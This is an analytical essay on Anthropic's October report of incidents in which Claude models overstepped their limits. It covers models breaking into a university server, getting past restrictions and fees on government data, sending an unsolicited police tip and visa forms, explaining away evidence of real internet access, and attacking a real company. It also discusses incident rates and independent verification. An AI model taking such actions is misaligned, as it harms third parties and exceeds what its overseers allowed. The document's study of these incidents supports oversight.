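Anthropic's comparison also covers alignment, where there is a good argument for it. Mythos 5 spent hours on its package and kept going after several failed attempts to open an account. It also explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. Most of the actions in the October report were much simpler. In the police tip case, Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

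However, the models in the earlier incidents had been told to attack something and told, falsely, that they were offline. In the university case, Mythos Preview's task was a scientific analysis, so it had much less reason to think that breaking into a server was part of the job. The case therefore does not fit well with Anthropic's September view that such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use. Its consequences were milder than those of the earlier incidents, but Claude would be expected to run commands through a software flaw only in a hacking exercise.

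The October cases also involved several models. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as an apparent outlier on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness, and it was responsible for at least two of the gated-data cases. But Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip, Mythos Preview entered the university's server and a weaker research model sent the visa forms, so retraining Mythos 5 alone would not have prevented those cases.

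Anthropic says its view of the October cases "may change with further analysis". It has already revised its view of the earlier incidents for the worse. In July it expressed "cautious optimism", but six weeks later it called the incidents serious. Its October judgment may not change in the same direction, but the earlier revision is a reason not to treat that judgment as final.

On the available evidence, "significantly less severe" fairly describes the cases involving the forms, the unpaid query and the link shorteners. It also fairly describes the harm done at the university, but it is much less convincing as a description of the access Claude gained there or its willingness to take it.

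### What the October report does not count

The October report doesn't give the total number of incidents or transcripts, or the share of runs that went wrong, so readers can learn what kinds of things Claude did but not how often.

The July report was more informative. Anthropic had found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In the British tests, nine of 43 runs were affected, or 21 percent. With only 43 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent, but even 11 percent is more than 2,000 times the July rate. The two results are compatible because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, including many in which it may never have gone online, whereas the British testers had switched the internet on.

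A list of cases can't show a rate or a trend without the number of runs in which they could have occurred. Suppose a company publishes four cases of wrongly submitted forms in the spring and 12 in the fall. The rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same, depending on how many runs the company reviewed each time.

| Runs reviewed (invented figures) | Spring rate, from 4 cases | Fall rate, from 12 cases | Change |
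|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, then 40,000 | 1 per 10,000 | 3 per 10,000 | Triples |
| 40,000, then 120,000 | 1 per 10,000 | 1 per 10,000 | None |
| 10,000, then 120,000 | 4 per 10,000 | 1 per 10,000 | Falls by three quarters |

The company's published list would be the same in all three situations, so an outsider could not tell whether its models were getting worse or its reviewers were reading more transcripts.

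How rare the incidents appear also depends on the denominator. The July and September incidents involved seven runs in total. That is about one in 69 million of all the transcripts in Anthropic's wider scan (481 million), and about one in 1.3 million of those that showed signs of internet access (9.2 million). Neither figure is very useful, because most of those transcripts did not come from a model attempting a hacking challenge. For the police tip, the most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude came across a form that a person would read.

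Anthropic would also have to decide what counts as one case. The 20 visa applications could count as one incident, because they came from the same exercise, or as 20, because the State Department received 20 forms. In July, Anthropic solved this problem by reporting both incidents and runs.

Anthropic could have included totals in the October report and noted that they were provisional. The review was unfinished and any count would soon have been out of date, which is a reasonable excuse for leaving them out. But the July review was only a week old when Anthropic published its figures, and Anthropic later corrected its account when it found a fourth incident.

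The missing figures also make it hard to say whether such behavior is becoming more common. After the July disclosures, Willison wrote that this was "turning into something of a pattern". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more cautious, arguing in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, although they did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. After many more disclosures, it is now hard to deny that models from several companies do this. The timing of the disclosures is still poor evidence of an increase, because companies began searching old transcripts in July and found older cases. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

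### Headlines and criticism

Engadget covered the October report under the headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). The headline attributes this description to Anthropic, which had used the much milder word "unintended". The police and visa forms were open to the public, so Claude did not have to break into anything to use them. The clearest break-in was at the university. Claude did get past restrictions on government data with the property map and the state agency's database, which gives the headline some support, but "tried" is an odd word there because Claude succeeded.

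The headline of Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, instead understates how serious some of the cases were. "Site limits" is a reasonable term for a fee or a token requirement, but it is too weak for running commands on a stranger's server. The headline also mentions only tests, although Southern writes in the summary that some of the actions happened during internal use.

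The three incidents reported in July were easier to summarize in a headline. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) used "compromised", which fitted all of them. The October report includes both an intrusion and a shortened link, and no single verb describes both accurately.

Other critics were more concerned with who checks the facts than with the wording. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, formerly led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stosz called it "encouraging" that Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed more incidents, but said this underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny. Without such verification, outsiders can judge whether "minimal" fits the cases Anthropic described, but they cannot check whether those were the worst ones.

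Some commentators blamed the tests more than the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argued that the cause of the September incidents "was not a model deciding to break out", because a faulty setup had put the models online and they believed what they had been told. This explains how the models reached the internet better than it explains what they did there, since Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. It also does little to excuse the October cases in which Claude was supposed to be online.

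### The case for disclosing minor incidents

Anthropic's critics would know far less about these cases if the company had not reported them. The Philadelphia police had Claude's message in their records for 81 days without realizing what it was. If journalists and officials treat a report of minor cases as harshly as a concealed break-in, companies will have less reason to look for such cases or to report the ones they find.

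Disclosure by one company can also lead others to check their own models. The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, which had identified all three of the July incidents by its second day. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other companies to check their models.

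Minor cases can also give early warning of serious ones. Anthropic had described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in its system cards before the July incidents, and it concluded in September that those incidents were more severe versions of known faults. Publishing the milder examples did not prevent the worse ones, but it gave researchers something to investigate before anyone was harmed. Dismissing the October cases because they did little damage is therefore risky, since a model that works around a fee may later use the same approach on a restriction that protects medical records.

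Critics can welcome the disclosure without excusing the conduct. The police, for example, could welcome Anthropic's decision to tell them about the tip and still object to how long it took. Outside checks are still needed when disclosure is voluntary, because the company chooses which cases to publish and how to describe them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted that it had not asked for one.
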